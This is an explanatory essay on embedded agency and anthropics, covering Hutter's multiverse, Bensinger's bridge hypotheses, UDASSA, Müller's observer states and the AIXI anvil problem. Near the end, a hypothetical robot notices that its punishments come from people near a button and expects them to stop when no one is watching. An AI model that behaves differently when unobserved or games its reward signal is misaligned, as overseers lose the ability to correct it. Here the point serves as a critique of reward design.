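Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the most inclusive multiverse of this kind, containing all computable universes. As in the previous section, an agent that knows only that it lives there can predict almost nothing. Hutter shows exactly how much information must be added to this hypothesis to make it useful.

Hutter pictures a table with one row for each program and one column for each bit of its output. A single program $\check q$ can print the whole table as one string by moving along the diagonals, which eventually reaches every entry. Some programs stop printing, and Hutter marks their missing bits as undefined. The position of each bit in the string follows a simple formula, so a fixed routine $r$ can recover any row from the string, given that row's program.

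Now take any physical theory $q$ with observer program $s$. In the universe that runs everything, an observer program $\check s$ made up of $r$, $q$ and $s$ recovers the universe of $q$ and then extracts the same observations. Its total length satisfies

$$\text{Length}(\check q)+\text{Length}(\check s)=\text{Length}(q)+\text{Length}(s)+O(1)$$

If the universe runs every program, a hypothesis must still specify our laws of physics, because they serve as the address of the agent's world among all the others. Suppose the laws take 16,000 bits and the machinery for running every program takes 300. The multiverse version then takes 16,300 bits, plus the same observer program, and makes identical predictions with $2^{300}$ times less weight. It is therefore nearly as good as any theory physicists might find, but someone must find that theory before they can write the address.

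The same reasoning shows that the line between world and observer is partly a matter of convention. Any program that prints the observations directly counts as a universe whose observer copies its output. The smallest total length under Hutter's rule is therefore that of the shortest program for the observations, up to a constant. Hutter tentatively suggests that a non-trivial $q$ in the best pair might be evidence for an objective reality. This seems hard to sustain, since moving material between $q$ and $s$ adds only a small fixed amount to the total length. The rule constrains what the observer will see next much more than it constrains which part of the description is the world.

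Hutter also uses the multiverse to justify preferring simple theories. He assumes that all computable universes exist and that an observer is equally likely to be in the universe of any program of at most $L$ bits. By the same padding argument that Rathmanner and Hutter use, the most likely continuation of the observations is then roughly the one with the shortest program, and each extra bit that a continuation needs halves its probability. Rathmanner and Hutter treat the programs as rival hypotheses about one world, whereas here the programs describe universes that all exist, so a preference for simplicity becomes a claim about which universe the observer is probably in.

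Two things limit the argument. To keep it short, Hutter considers only observers who see their entire universe, so the proof does not cover the charge for a location inside a universe. He also points out that nearly as many programs as fit the shortest theory can lead to completely different predictions. He recommends weighting all the theories that fit, as the Solomonoff prior does, instead of trusting the shortest alone. (A weighted average over pairs also has to divide belief when several locations in one universe match the same observations, which raises problems of its own.)

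### Cai and its two explanations

Even an agent that knows its exact position needs a way to translate events there into its own observations. Bensinger calls a hypothesis about this translation a bridge hypothesis. His *Naturalized Induction* sequence introduces the idea with an imaginary agent, Cai, which experiences colours in groups of four and has to predict the next group. It has experienced four groups so far: cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta; cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow; cyan, yellow, cyan, magenta; and cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow.

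Cai believes that its world is a three-by-three grid of white, gray and black tiles that change according to fixed laws, and that Cai itself is the black tile in the middle. In this world, tiles don't affect each other diagonally, so only the four adjacent tiles can affect Cai. Cai reads the four colours in each group as those of the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order.

Bensinger gives Cai two hypotheses. Both translate black as cyan, white as yellow and gray as magenta, but they differ over the northern tile, which looked yellow in the second group and cyan in the third. Hypothesis A allows no exceptions to the translation, so the tile must have turned from white to black. The laws of the grid therefore need special clauses for when a white tile turns black and when a black one turns white. Hypothesis B adds one exception to the translation, that a gray tile to the north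 looks cyan. The northern tile in the third group was therefore gray, and the grid needs only one law, that adjacent gray and white tiles swap shades.

Both hypotheses fit all sixteen colours but predict different colours after that. Hypothesis B has simpler physics than A, but it needs a more complicated bridge to account for Cai's vision. If Cai compared only their physics, it would choose B.

Bridges can also connect an agent's experience with its own hardware. A machine that inspected its circuits might learn that they have high and low voltages but would still need to find out which voltage corresponds to a 1 in its data. Other bridges link a decision, as the agent experiences it, to a movement in the world. In a reply to a reader of *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses*, Bensinger adds that a complete bridge for an agent that can die would state which physical conditions correspond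 to having no experience. The agent can never confirm this part of the bridge by dying, though it can revise it while alive.

Bensinger wants an agent to assign probabilities to bridges and update them, which requires a prior over bridges. If the agent's designers wrote in one fixed bridge instead, he objects, they would be claiming a certainty about physics and perception that they don't have. A fixed bridge would also fail when the hardware changed. In his example, expanding a visual cortex onto new hardware might produce experiences that the old bridge did not cover.

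### What prior should a bridge have?

One option, Hutter's rule, is to give a bit of bridge the same weight as a bit of physics. To see how much the weighting matters, suppose that Cai's hypothesis A takes 60 bits of physics and 10 of bridge, and hypothesis B takes 45 and 20 (invented numbers). With equal weights the totals are 70 and 65, so B is ahead by 32 to 1. If bridge bits count double, the totals are 80 and 85, and A is ahead by 32 to 1. If bridge bits don't count at all, B is ahead by $2^{15}$, or about 33,000 to 1. Further observations could overturn any of these odds, but Cai has to make its next prediction before it gets them.

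Penalizing the complexity of bridge hypotheses too little or too much gives absurd results. If the penalty is almost zero, Cai could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule connecting each of its atoms to some complicated experience. If the penalty is too high, Cai would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own mental states, because that makes the bridge hypothesis trivial. Bensinger worries in *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses* that any permanent distinction between physical and bridge hypotheses risks setting the wrong penalties for one of them.

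If the prior penalizes each bit of the bridge as much as each bit of the world, a hypothesis gains no advantage by moving complexity into the bridge. A bridge from the apricot to the agent's experiences would have to be about as long as the experiences it accounts for, and a bridge that picks our laws out of the universe that runs every program has to contain those laws. The equal penalty also makes it less important whether Cai classifies the odd behaviour of northern gray tiles as optics or as perception, because it adds the same number of bits either way.

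There is a case for giving the universe and the bridge different priors, though. The laws of physics seem short to state but extremely hard to compute, whereas reading a camera's signal off a finished simulation may be easy to compute but long to describe. One proposal is therefore to draw the universe from the Solomonoff prior and the bridge from a distribution based on computational difficulty. The bridge is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads one symbol at a time and looks up its next state in a table. Sampling a bridge means picking a number of states, with large numbers fairly likely, and then filling in the table at random.

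This appears to invite exactly the trick that equal charges prevented. The physics could be the short program that runs everything, and a large random automaton might happen to select the output of one useful program. The reply is a counting argument. Suppose the useful program is $n$ bits long and its output carries the program's own text as a label. An automaton needs about one state per bit to recognize the label. If the automaton has $m$ states in all and reads bits, each of the $n$ relevant states has two entries in the table, and each entry is correct with probability $1/m$. There are $m!/(m-n)!$ ways to choose which states play the $n$ roles, so the chance that the right machinery occurs somewhere in the table is about

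$$\frac{m!}{(m-n)!}\,m^{-2n}\approx m^{-n}$$

If the program had been in the physics part, its weight would have been $2^{-n}$. For a program of 100 bits and an automaton of 1,000 states, that is about $10^{-30}$, compared with $10^{-300}$ through the bridge. Selecting the laws through the bridge is therefore far less probable than stating them as physics.

The count answers the objection, but it applies to the true bridge as well. If reading the agent's camera correctly takes 100 particular states, a random table is just as unlikely to contain them. So the proposal still penalizes elaborate bridges. Its main effect is to remove the advantage that an automaton with a regular, easily described table has over one of the same size with an irregular table. The proposal is also only a sketch. On any given data, the combined prior differs from Solomonoff's by at most a constant factor, because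 each includes the other as a component with positive weight. The convergence theorem holds despite such a factor, but the factor can be large enough to determine which of two universes an agent believes it is in.

### Can an agent do without a bridge?

Bensinger argues that an agent that learns from experience needs both a way to take in data and something the data can revise. Without a bridge between them, Cai would collect colours and never change a belief. Separating observations from the world may seem suspiciously dualist. If an agent is entirely physical, a complete and accurate description of the world already includes its observations, so the bridge should eventually disappear. Bensinger replies that the best model of a single universe may still use more than one kind of representation.

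The only exception he considers plausible is updateless decision theory, which Jim Babcock, Vladimir Slepnev and Wei Dai suggested to him as an alternative. An updateless agent keeps the same beliefs about which universe it is in, whatever it observes. It chooses among policies, each of which assigns an output to every possible input, by considering what would happen in each universe if its algorithm implemented that policy. A comment on Oesterheld's *Naturalized induction* describes the agent as choosing the fact that "this source code implements this policy".

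The agent knows its own source code and tries to prove theorems about a program that describes the world. Suppose a chip in this world is connected to a light sensor and a lamp. If the agent can prove that the chip computes the same function as its own algorithm, it can also prove statements such as "if my algorithm outputs 1 on input 0, the lamp goes on in the dark". It finds the relevant transistors while constructing the proof, so it doesn't need a separate hypothesis that a particular voltage is its observation. Defenders compare this with ordinary uses of mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no computer will ever find a counterexample to it, and we can draw that conclusion without a special law connecting the theorem to the computer.

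Oesterheld's *Naturalized induction* agrees that the problem affects most theories of rational choice, but not those in which the agent reasons about its own algorithm in this way. Critics accept that this approach may deal with one aspect of bridging, but object that the agent also needs a general method for judging what follows from mathematical statements it can't yet prove, which updateless decision theory doesn't specify. It also needs a prior over universes and a way to recognize its own algorithm in a world that contains only atoms or cells. Changing the agent's hardware is again awkward, because a policy defined on the old inputs doesn't specify how to respond to a new sensor. Defenders answer that any capable reasoner has to solve most of these problems anyway, so reducing bridges to them is progress.

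The approach is also limited because it produces decisions, not expectations about what the agent will see. We can get a prediction by asking what the agent would guess if it were rewarded for accuracy, but the answer depends on how much the agent cares about being right in each universe. Its values therefore partly determine a prediction that previously depended on its beliefs. Those values must also refer to the world as the program describes it. An agent that wants more paperclips has to define a paperclip in terms of the universe's basic components, although at first it knows only what paperclips look like. It still has to connect appearances with physics, now to specify what it wants.

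## How should belief be divided among copies and locations?

One universe may contain several places where an observer is having exactly the agent's current experience. Hutter's rule does not divide belief among these places, because it selects a single shortest pair of programs, one that prints a universe and one that finds the observer in it. An agent that averages over all pairs needs a weight for every matching place, and these weights also affect how strongly it believes in each universe.

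UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption", is a proposal to base these weights on program length as well. According to Issa Rice's wiki page *UDASSA*, Wei Dai first proposed it on the everything-list mailing list, and the computer scientist Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011. Finney (2005) gave an early summary for the same list in *UD + ASSA*.

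### Drawing an observer-moment

An observer-moment is one observer's state of experience at one time. Finney gets observer-moments by cutting a stream of consciousness into pieces so short that nothing perceptible changes within them. Under the absolute self-selection assumption, you reason as if your present observer-moment were a random draw from all observer-moments. UDASSA adds that the draw follows the Solomonoff weights. If each observer-moment $o$ has an encoding as a finite string, the probability of drawing it is

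$$P(o)=\frac{m(o)}{\sum_{o'}m(o')},\qquad m(o)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=o}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where the sum for $m(o)$ runs over the programs that print $o$ and halt. The denominator covers only strings that encode observer-moments. Finney's own wording is looser: "You are more likely to be a high measure information object." (Measure is his word for weight.) He admits that this seems to imply you might be a table or the number 3, and he responds by considering only objects of a similar nature and complexity to ourselves.

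Finney suspects that observers like us get most of their weight from two-part programs like Hutter's pairs, which can be much shorter than a program that spells out the observer directly. If he is right, then approximately

$$m(o)\approx\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}L_q(o),\qquad L_q(o)=\sum_{s\,:\,U(s,U(q))=o}2^{-\ell(s)}$$

Here $q$ and $s$ have the same roles as in Hutter's rule, except that $s$ prints one moment instead of a whole life. The location weight of $o$ in the universe of $q$ is $L_q(o)$. An agent whose experience is $o$ assigns that universe belief in proportion to $2^{-\ell(q)}L_q(o)$, and divides this belief among the matching places in proportion to $2^{-\ell(s)}$.

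For example, suppose one universe takes 500 bits to describe and contains the agent's experience once, at a 100-bit address. Another takes 503 bits but contains the experience 16 times, each at a 100-bit address. Their weights are $2^{-600}$ and $16\times2^{-603}=2^{-599}$, so the agent favours the more complex universe by 2 to 1. Copies cannot raise a universe's weight without limit, because by Kraft's inequality the total location weight is at most one.

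### Sleeping Beauty under two location codes

UDASSA has two better-known alternatives. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were drawn at random from all the actual observers in a chosen reference class. Under the self-indication assumption, you multiply each universe's probability by the number of observers in it who might be you. Both treat the observers who might be you within one universe as equally likely.

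Self-sampling and self-indication disagree about Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her once, on Monday. On tails they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of Monday. All these wakings feel the same to her. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads? Self-sampling gives 1/2 if the reference class is her wakings, because she would have this experience whichever way the coin landed. Self-indication gives 1/3, because there are twice as many wakings on tails.

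UDASSA can give either answer, depending on how the location program specifies a waking. Suppose the heads and tails universes have programs of equal length, and the location program identifies a waking by its index. On heads there is one waking, so the index takes no bits. On tails there are two, so it takes one bit, which halves the weight of each waking. The two tails wakings together then weigh as much as the heads waking, so heads has probability 1/2.

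Now suppose the location program uses coordinates of a fixed length, such as the time since the universe began, written in $k$ bits. Every waking then has weight $2^{-k}$. Tails has two wakings and heads has one, so heads has probability 1/3.

| Location code | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index among wakings | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
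| Fixed-length coordinates | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The Solomonoff prior includes both kinds of program. Let $x$ be the location weight of the heads waking through the index, and $y$ its weight through the coordinates. On tails the two wakings have a total weight of $x$ through the index and $2y$ through the coordinates. Beauty's probability for heads is therefore

$$P(\text{heads})=\frac{x+y}{2x+3y}$$

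which always lies between 1/3 and 1/2. If one method is ten bits shorter than the other, it has 1024 times as much weight, and the answer is practically the one that method gives on its own. It isn't obvious which is shorter. Coordinates may be long but are easy to use, whereas an index needs a program that can recognize a waking in the output of a physics program.

### Copies and thicker computers

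Christiano counts each copy separately, as specifying locations by coordinates suggests. If someone makes a perfect copy of you, two location programs of about equal length pick out your experience instead of one, so the two copies together have twice the weight of one uncopied person. Finney agrees that even exact copies count. But a location program could instead locate you before the copying, follow you through time, and use one extra bit to specify which copy to follow. Copying would then divide your weight between the copies and leave the total the same.

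Neither version gives the probability of becoming one copy or the other. Suppose someone copies you, and an hour later copies the copy. There are now three people, one of whom is the original. Should you have expected to remain the original with probability 1/2, as the first copying suggests, or 1/3, as the final count suggests? UDASSA doesn't answer this, because it assigns a weight to each observer-moment but doesn't connect the moments into lives.

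Christiano also considers a computer two atoms thick that runs a simulation of a person. Splitting it down the middle produces two computers, each one atom thick and running the same simulation independently. If each computer counted once regardless of thickness, splitting would double the amount of experience. It is hard to say when this doubling would happen, because the layers may have been able to run independently while they were still touching, and the separated computers might keep comparing their states and destroy themselves if they disagreed. Using coordinates avoids this problem because one program points to each layer both before and after the split, so the total weight doesn't change. A simulation on the thick computer therefore counts twice as much as the same simulation on a thin one.

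On this view, if the person in the simulation cares only about her expected weight, she should be indifferent between moving to a computer half as thick and letting a coin toss decide whether the simulation ends, since both halve that weight. This is strange because she could never feel the change in thickness. Thickness also affects what she should believe. If a two-layer computer loses a layer on heads and keeps both on tails, she should afterwards give odds of 2 to 1 that the coin landed tails.

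A location program that tracks the computer through time avoids both results, because it can follow a thinning computer about as easily as an unchanged one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the related objection that Christiano's verdict assumes the shortest location programs select atoms or points in space. A program that selected from a list of computers would ignore their thickness. The example shows that coordinates avoid a puzzle about splitting, but it gives no reason to think that the shortest programs use coordinates.

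### Infinite universes and Boltzmann brains

The self-indication assumption works badly when the number of observers may be infinite. Suppose a coin toss decides whether there are a million identical people in numbered rooms or infinitely many. Under the assumption, each person should be certain that there are infinitely many and should assign the same probability to being in each room, but infinitely many equal probabilities cannot sum to one.

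UDASSA can give the rooms unequal probabilities. Suppose the location program gives room $n$ a weight of $1/(n(n+1))$. Room 1 gets half the total weight, room 10 gets 1/110, and the first million rooms together get all but about a millionth. A universe with infinitely many rooms therefore has almost the same total location weight as one with a million, and the occupants' belief about the coin stays close to even.

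A similar argument reduces the problem of the "presumptuous philosopher", who favors one cosmological theory over another by a trillion to one merely because it implies a trillion times as many observers like her. Suppose a universe has $V$ places with addresses of equal length, and $n$ of them match the agent's experience. Each address takes $\log_2 V$ bits, so the location weight is $n/V$. If the universe were a trillion times larger and had a trillion times as many matching observers, this ratio would be the same. Finney's *Problems with the Universal Distribution* similarly bases a universe's contribution on its own measure and the fraction of its resources involved in the observer-moment. More densely populated universes still get more weight, so part of the problem remains.

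Some cosmological theories imply that the universe will last long enough for random fluctuations to produce vast numbers of Boltzmann brains, which form with false memories and quickly disintegrate. If enough of them match your present experience, simple counting implies that you are almost certainly one of them. UDASSA's defenders reply that a Boltzmann brain takes a very long description to locate. Carlsmith compares it to a copy of *Hamlet* in a library of every possible book of some great length. If another copy stands on a pedestal outside, "the book on the pedestal" is a far shorter description of the play than any directions through the shelves.

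We can also bound the total weight of all the Boltzmann brains. Suppose a fluctuation matches your state with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ at each place, and that matches are no more common at places with short addresses. Since the location weights of all places sum to at most one, the matching fluctuations have an expected total weight of at most $\varepsilon$, however long the universe lasts. If your state takes a billion bits to specify and fluctuations are like coin flips, $\varepsilon$ is about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. Specifying an ordinary brain takes only an address of the length Hutter estimated and a program to read the brain's state. If addresses start from something like the Big Bang, so that early places have short ones, the ordinary brain has far more weight than all the Boltzmann brains combined. Under an index that gave every matching observer equal weight, the Boltzmann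 brains would again have more.

Quantum theory raises a similar worry if every possible outcome occurs in some branch of the universe. There are so many branches that the address of one could be longer than the whole observer-moment. But an observer-moment records very few of these outcomes, so an enormous number of branches contain it, and their weights add up. If the location program selects branches with their quantum probabilities, only the outcomes that left a trace in the observer-moment add to its description length. The program must then contain the rule for those probabilities. Christiano thinks the usual quantum rule is probably simpler than its competitors, but he treats it as one more law that the agent learns from experience.

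### Carlsmith's objections

Carlsmith accepts that UDASSA may help with infinities but finds it much less plausible for finite cases, because it treats identical people differently for no good reason. For example, a million identical people might occupy white rooms numbered from 1 to 1,000,000. On the machine he uses for illustration, each extra symbol divides a program's weight by three. The number 10 has three more binary digits than the number 1, so a location program that uses room numbers makes each occupant 27 times as confident of being in room 1 as in room 10.

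Carlsmith tests this with a bet. Someone wakes you once in room 1 and once in room 2, and at each waking you have no memory of the other. Your probabilities for the rooms are 75 and 25 per cent, so a bet that pays $30 in room 1 and costs $70 in room 2 has an expected profit of $5. But you will accept it at both wakings and lose $40 overall. Carlsmith does not believe he would find himself in room 1 three times out of four, and it's hard to see why anyone would believe that, since each room contains one waking.

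Defenders of UDASSA can say that the room-number example exaggerates the real differences between locations. Carlsmith answers that each bit has a large effect, and that distinguishing many people takes many bits. Milder differences would also bring back the presumptuous conclusions that UDASSA was supposed to avoid. Some defenders interpret the weights as how much they care about each person, so they no longer claim that you are more likely to be one occupant than another. Carlsmith thinks this looks like prejudice based on computer science. Someone who accepted it might give the person in room 1 a lollipop instead of saving the arm of the person in room 100.

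Carlsmith concedes that ordinary probabilities over infinitely many people must favour some of them. You could weight people equally in finite cases and unequally in infinite ones, but then you would need to know whether infinitely many more rooms existed before you could compare rooms 1 and 2. His objection therefore seems strongest as a reason not to treat unequal weights in finite cases as a discovery about who you are, though a rule that also covers infinite cases may still require them.

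He also argues that we have almost no idea what UDASSA implies. In one of his examples, a coin toss creates ten people on heads and ninety on tails. The self-indication assumption gives heads a probability of 1/10, and the self-sampling assumption gives 1/2. Under UDASSA, the answer depends on the shortest location program, which might use features such as the prime numbers on the doors or the sizes of the hats on the rooms. Someone who doesn't know the shortest program could reasonably spread belief evenly over the ten people in the heads universe, but they have no similar default for dividing belief between heads and tails.

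The two-part formula may also be wrong. A short program could use the same bits to specify the physics and to locate the observer, for instance by reading the text of the physics program as coordinates. An observer at those coordinates would have an unusually short address, and we could no longer compare locations without considering the whole program. The sum over all programs includes such programs, so they don't count against it, but they make it harder to estimate. Most conclusions about UDASSA rely on the two-part form.

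Carlsmith is also puzzled that he isn't a quark, since a particle is much easier to specify in the language of physics than an observer. Restricting the draw to observer-moments avoids this result, and he admits that rival theories also assume we are observers. The restriction makes UDASSA less ambitious, however, because program length alone no longer determines what you should expect to be.

One argument for UDASSA is that it isn't dogmatic about sampling. King and Ravid, in *UDASSA*, point out that its likelihood ratio to any other sampling assumption has a bound that depends only on that assumption's complexity. This is another case of dominance, because if a program of $c$ bits can carry out a rival rule for choosing observers, UDASSA gives every experience at least $2^{-c}$ times the probability that the rival does. An agent that started with the wrong view of its location could therefore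 learn from its mistakes. Carlsmith replies that dividing belief among several theories of self-location gives much the same benefit without using program lengths.

### Why Dai gave it up

In a comment on Christiano's *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, Dai wrote that UDASSA had been his main approach until he abandoned it for updateless decision theory. He had given his reasons several years earlier in *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (Dai, 2007), which imagines that a mad scientist has uploaded you to a computer and rolls a ten-sided die. If you guess correctly whether it landed on 0, he will support your family. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 copies of you before you answer. The copies are identical and deterministic, so they all give the same answer.

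If every copy has the same weight, your probability for 0 is

$$\frac{0.1\times91}{0.1\times91+0.9\times1}=0.91$$

Yet Dai would answer that it did not land on 0, because that answer supports his family in nine times as many universes, and the number of copies makes no difference to the family. He concludes that a decision should depend on the measure of the outcomes it affects, not on the measure of the observer-moment that makes it. He thinks UDASSA seems right because nobody can yet copy minds, and without copying the two measures are proportional.

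Stathis Papaioannou replied on the mailing list that Dai had copied the agent but not the family, and that the choice would be different if the agent wanted a reward for itself. Finney asked what would happen if the copies lived apart for several days and became 91 different people. He said it would then seem compelling to believe you were in the larger group, but you would still want to answer that the die did not land on 0. He took this as a sign that people can ignore a belief they hold when making such a choice, so the example does not refute the belief. Dai answered that if we always ignore the probability when we choose, we don't need it.

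A correct calculation can use the probability of 0.91 if it counts the family's reward once, not 91 times. The copies share the reward, so each can count itself as responsible for 1/91 of it. Guessing 0 is then worth $0.91/91=0.01$ to each copy, and guessing otherwise is worth 0.09, which gives Dai's ratio of nine to one. The example therefore shows that a belief about one's location is not enough to make a decision. It doesn't show that the belief is incorrect, though Dai's point that it may be unnecessary still stands.

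A reader of Dai's later repost, *UDT2 and against UD+ASSA*, questions the 0.91 because specifying one of the copies takes extra bits, so the Solomonoff prior may give only 0.1. Coordinates give the higher value and an index gives the lower one, as with Sleeping Beauty.

Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, objects to the universal distribution because the choice of universal machine that defines it is arbitrary, and because it covers only computable structures, which are a small part of mathematics. Dai asks how we can be sure that uncomputable structures don't exist. He tried replacing program length with the length of a description in set theory, but he still had to choose one formal theory and left some conceivable structures out. His solution was to stop looking for an objective measure and treat the weights as how much an agent cares about each outcome.

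*is induction unformalizable?* uses an example to show the danger of excluding uncomputable structures. Aliens offer to sell boxes that solve the halting problem, and humanity's best scientists find no sign of fraud in a free sample. An AI built on UDASSA still forbids the purchase, because it gives zero weight to the hypothesis that the boxes work, and no further tests can raise a weight of zero. Bruno Marchal replied to Dai that even a system as simple as Peano arithmetic can prove that uncomputable things must exist. But a system can prove theorems about uncomputable functions and still give zero probability to a universe that contains a machine for computing one.

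### Starting from the observer's state

In *Law without law*, Müller (2019) starts with observer states, without assuming a universe that contains the observer, and tries to show why an observer would seem to live in a universe with simple laws. An observer state is a finite string of bits that encodes all of an observer's memory and present observations, including those it isn't conscious of. An observer in state $x$ next moves to $x0$ or $x1$, with probabilities given by the Solomonoff prior's predictions for the next bit, rescaled to sum to one.

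Müller regards these probabilities as objective chances, not as the observer's beliefs. An insect crawling towards the edge of a table has a high chance of falling next, even if it is too simple to believe anything. Since the choice of universal machine is arbitrary, he accepts only predictions that are the same for every machine. His theory also describes the passage from one moment to the next, which UDASSA leaves out. It does not assume that one can always count observers, so someone facing a computer simulation of their own brain asks only how likely each possible next state is.

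His first result is that regularities tend to persist. Consider any test of observer states that a program can carry out, such as whether more than 90 per cent of the bits are ones. Müller requires that an observer who passes the test can always pass it again at the next step. If $p(0\mid1^n)$ is the chance of failing after passing $n$ times in a row, then

$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}p(0\mid 1^n)<\infty$$

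The chance of failing therefore shrinks to zero. The proof reuses the convergence argument for deterministic environments. That argument applies because an algorithm can construct an infinite sequence that always passes the test, and the prior gives this sequence positive weight.

The theorem applies equally to the tests "the last bit is 1" and "the last bit is 1 up to step $N$ and 0 afterwards". Before step $N$, an observer who has seen only ones has passed both tests, and the theorem doesn't settle which regularity will continue because it describes only the long run. Müller expects the simpler regularity to become reliable sooner.

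The next theorem concerns laws that involve chance. If $\mu$ is a computable probability measure, then

$$\mathbf P\bigl\{\mathbf P(b\mid x_1\ldots x_n)-\mu(b\mid x_1\ldots x_n)\to0\ \text{for both bits } b\bigr\}\ \ge\ 2^{-K(\mu)}$$

where $\mathbf P$ is the rescaled Solomonoff prior. With at least the probability on the right, the observer's chances come to match the law $\mu$. The observer can then predict its future by modelling a short program that generates $\mu$, and Müller identifies the computation this program performs with the apparent external world. The observer's own state is a small part of the computation, which a "locator function" reads out. Because a short program starts in a simple state, an observer who works backwards will find simpler and simpler states until it reaches something like a Big Bang.

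The lower bound is highest for simple laws, but it is small for any law of realistic size. For a law of 16,000 bits, Hutter's lower guess for our physics, it guarantees a probability of only $2^{-16{,}000}$. Müller also does not know whether the chances converge to some computable law with probability one. He then assumes that they do, so his account of the apparent external world depends on this assumption as well as on the theorem.

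Another theorem explains why two observers would seem to share a world. Suppose Alice's apparent world contains a creature, Bob, whose state can be read out by a computable function. The laws of Alice's world give probabilities for what she will see happen to Bob, while Müller's postulates give probabilities for what an observer in Bob's state will experience. By the theorem, the two converge as Bob's state grows, with probability one under the laws of Alice's world. The proof applies Solomonoff's convergence theorem to the probabilities in Alice's world. The theorem requires that Bob survive forever, keep receiving new bits, and never lose an old one. If his state is too short, the two sets of probabilities may differ greatly, and Alice may then see Bob do things that an observer in his state would almost certainly not experience. Müller calls such a Bob a "probabilistic zombie".

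All three theorems assume that each new observer state contains the whole of the previous one, so observers never forget. Müller calls his postulates "deficient" for this reason. He would prefer a theory in which states can also lose information, but he doesn't know how to define its probabilities. He suggests it may need observer states with more structure than strings of bits.

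## Does an ordinary Solomonoff inductor learn that it is embedded?

AIXI's prior has no hypothesis that describes the computer AIXI runs on. A robot that ran a close approximation of AIXI might still learn from experience that it has a body and that some events damage it. Critics doubt that it could learn in this way which events would destroy it. In their standard example, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the anvil problem, the robot drops an anvil on its own head to see what will happen.

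### Why the robot might drop the anvil

AIXI's hypotheses predict only percepts, so a hypothesis about the anvil can only be about what the robot will perceive next. In *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue with an invented defender of the theory, Bensinger suggests that a robot that has spent its whole life in a laboratory will probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory after the anvil hits it. If the robot has studied its camera, it might expect a clearer view once the lens is gone.

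Lesser damage causes a similar problem. AIXI's formula assumes that the agent will choose every later action by the same rule, with a complete memory of its history. If engineers scanned the robot's memory chips and fed AIXI the readings, AIXI would learn to predict them. But it would not conclude that breaking the chips would make it forget, because no hypothesis about the readings changes the formula.

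One possible fix is to let hypotheses end, either by allowing programs to halt or by adding a third symbol, 2, that means death and can be followed only by more 2s. Bensinger argues that this makes death possible but not likely, because a program that prints the robot's history and then 2s forever is always longer than some program that prints the same history and then more 0s and 1s. Both programs fit the data, so the robot favours the shorter one.

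His opponent points out that after seeing 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, an inductor should expect 2 and then zeros forever. Bensinger agrees, but says that the history of a robot at the edge of a cliff won't resemble a countdown. The robot's earlier runs of zeros all ended, and so did its earlier punishments. He compares the robot to someone who has cut and burned himself in unlikely ways all morning while trying to make toast, and must now judge whether the universe will end if he tries again.

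This argument is partly mistaken about the standard prior. As a comment on *The Problem with AIXI* points out, some programs loop forever without printing anything more, so the prior already includes histories that end. An ending also doesn't always take extra bits. For example, a program could simulate the robot's world and print a bit whenever it finds a signal on the camera's cable. After the anvil cuts the cable, this program would keep searching and print nothing, even though it contains no instruction to stop. A program that reads the voltage at a fixed point in space would instead keep printing whatever it found there. Both programs match everything the robot has seen, so their relative weight depends only on their lengths.

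Bensinger's deeper complaint still applies after this correction. AIXI looks for the simplest program that could print its percepts, whereas he wants an agent to look for the simplest lawful universe in which such percepts are likely to arise. In such a universe, the laws of physics imply that an anvil that crushes the agent's computer ends its perceptions. For AIXI, this follows only if the shortest way of reading percepts out of the physics also stops producing them when the computer is crushed.

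### What it can learn from damage it survives

Specialists in AIXI reply that the robot doesn't need the idea of death. A computable environment can produce an unchanging black picture with the lowest possible reward forever, which is just as bad for AIXI as no picture at all. They treat damaged hardware the same way. If a loose wire moves the left arm when the robot has chosen to move the right, the robot is in an environment where that action has a different effect, and AIXI's class of environments includes this one as long as the change is computable.

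According to a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, Hutter expects that the anvil problem won't matter in practice. The robot would learn about its body by watching itself through its camera, much as people see their own hand when they write. It could model all of its hardware except perhaps the part that produces and stores the action bits. Defenders add that any learner is ignorant of a danger until something teaches it, and one gives the example of his children, who he says would have maimed or killed themselves long ago without supervision.

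An agent can use its experience to predict the effects of an event it has never been through. Another commenter imagines that AIXI runs on several machines in different places, which share their data. Whenever it loses a machine, it can no longer see or act in that place. Suppose it had ten machines and has lost nine. The rule that a wrecked machine sends only zeros fits all nine cases and also covers the tenth. A hypothesis that needs 20 extra bits to make an exception for the tenth machine has about a millionth of that rule's weight. The simplicity prior therefore leads the agent to expect only zeros after it loses its last machine.

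This works because the tenth case looks like the other nine. Bensinger reminds his opponent that some people believe partial brain damage impairs the mind but complete destruction of the brain frees it. They agree with everyone else about every injury that anyone has survived, so no such injury is evidence against their view. A robot with a single body has a similar problem. If it watches an anvil crush an identical robot, its own percepts continue, so although it can infer that an anvil would stop its body from moving too, it can't infer what it would see afterward. A person who sees someone die, by contrast, draws a conclusion about a class of beings that includes himself.

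Engineers might try to teach the robot what it can't safely find out for itself by lowering its reward a little whenever it lifts the anvil or approaches a cliff. Bensinger objects that the robot would then learn which things its engineers consider deadly, and would not fear a danger they had overlooked. It might also suspect that a large reward lies at the bottom of the cliff and decide that finding out is worth a brief punishment. If it noticed that the punishments came from people near a button, it could expect them to stop when nobody was there. A mountain-rescue robot has to work near cliffs anyway, where a single wrong step would destroy it.

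Another way to teach the robot is to interfere harmlessly with its processor, so that it sometimes does something it did not choose. The usual extension of AIXI to such cases would learn little from this, because it treats the altered actions as if a friend had briefly taken over the controls of its video game, which reveals nothing about the game. One modification has the agent ignore its record of past actions, work out what it would have chosen at each step, and compare this with what the camera shows. It can then learn which physical events cause a mismatch, and infer that crushing the processor would cause a permanent one. If a computable process corrupts its actions, the modified agent provably gets the same percepts, with the same probabilities, as an undamaged AIXI in an environment that does the corrupting.

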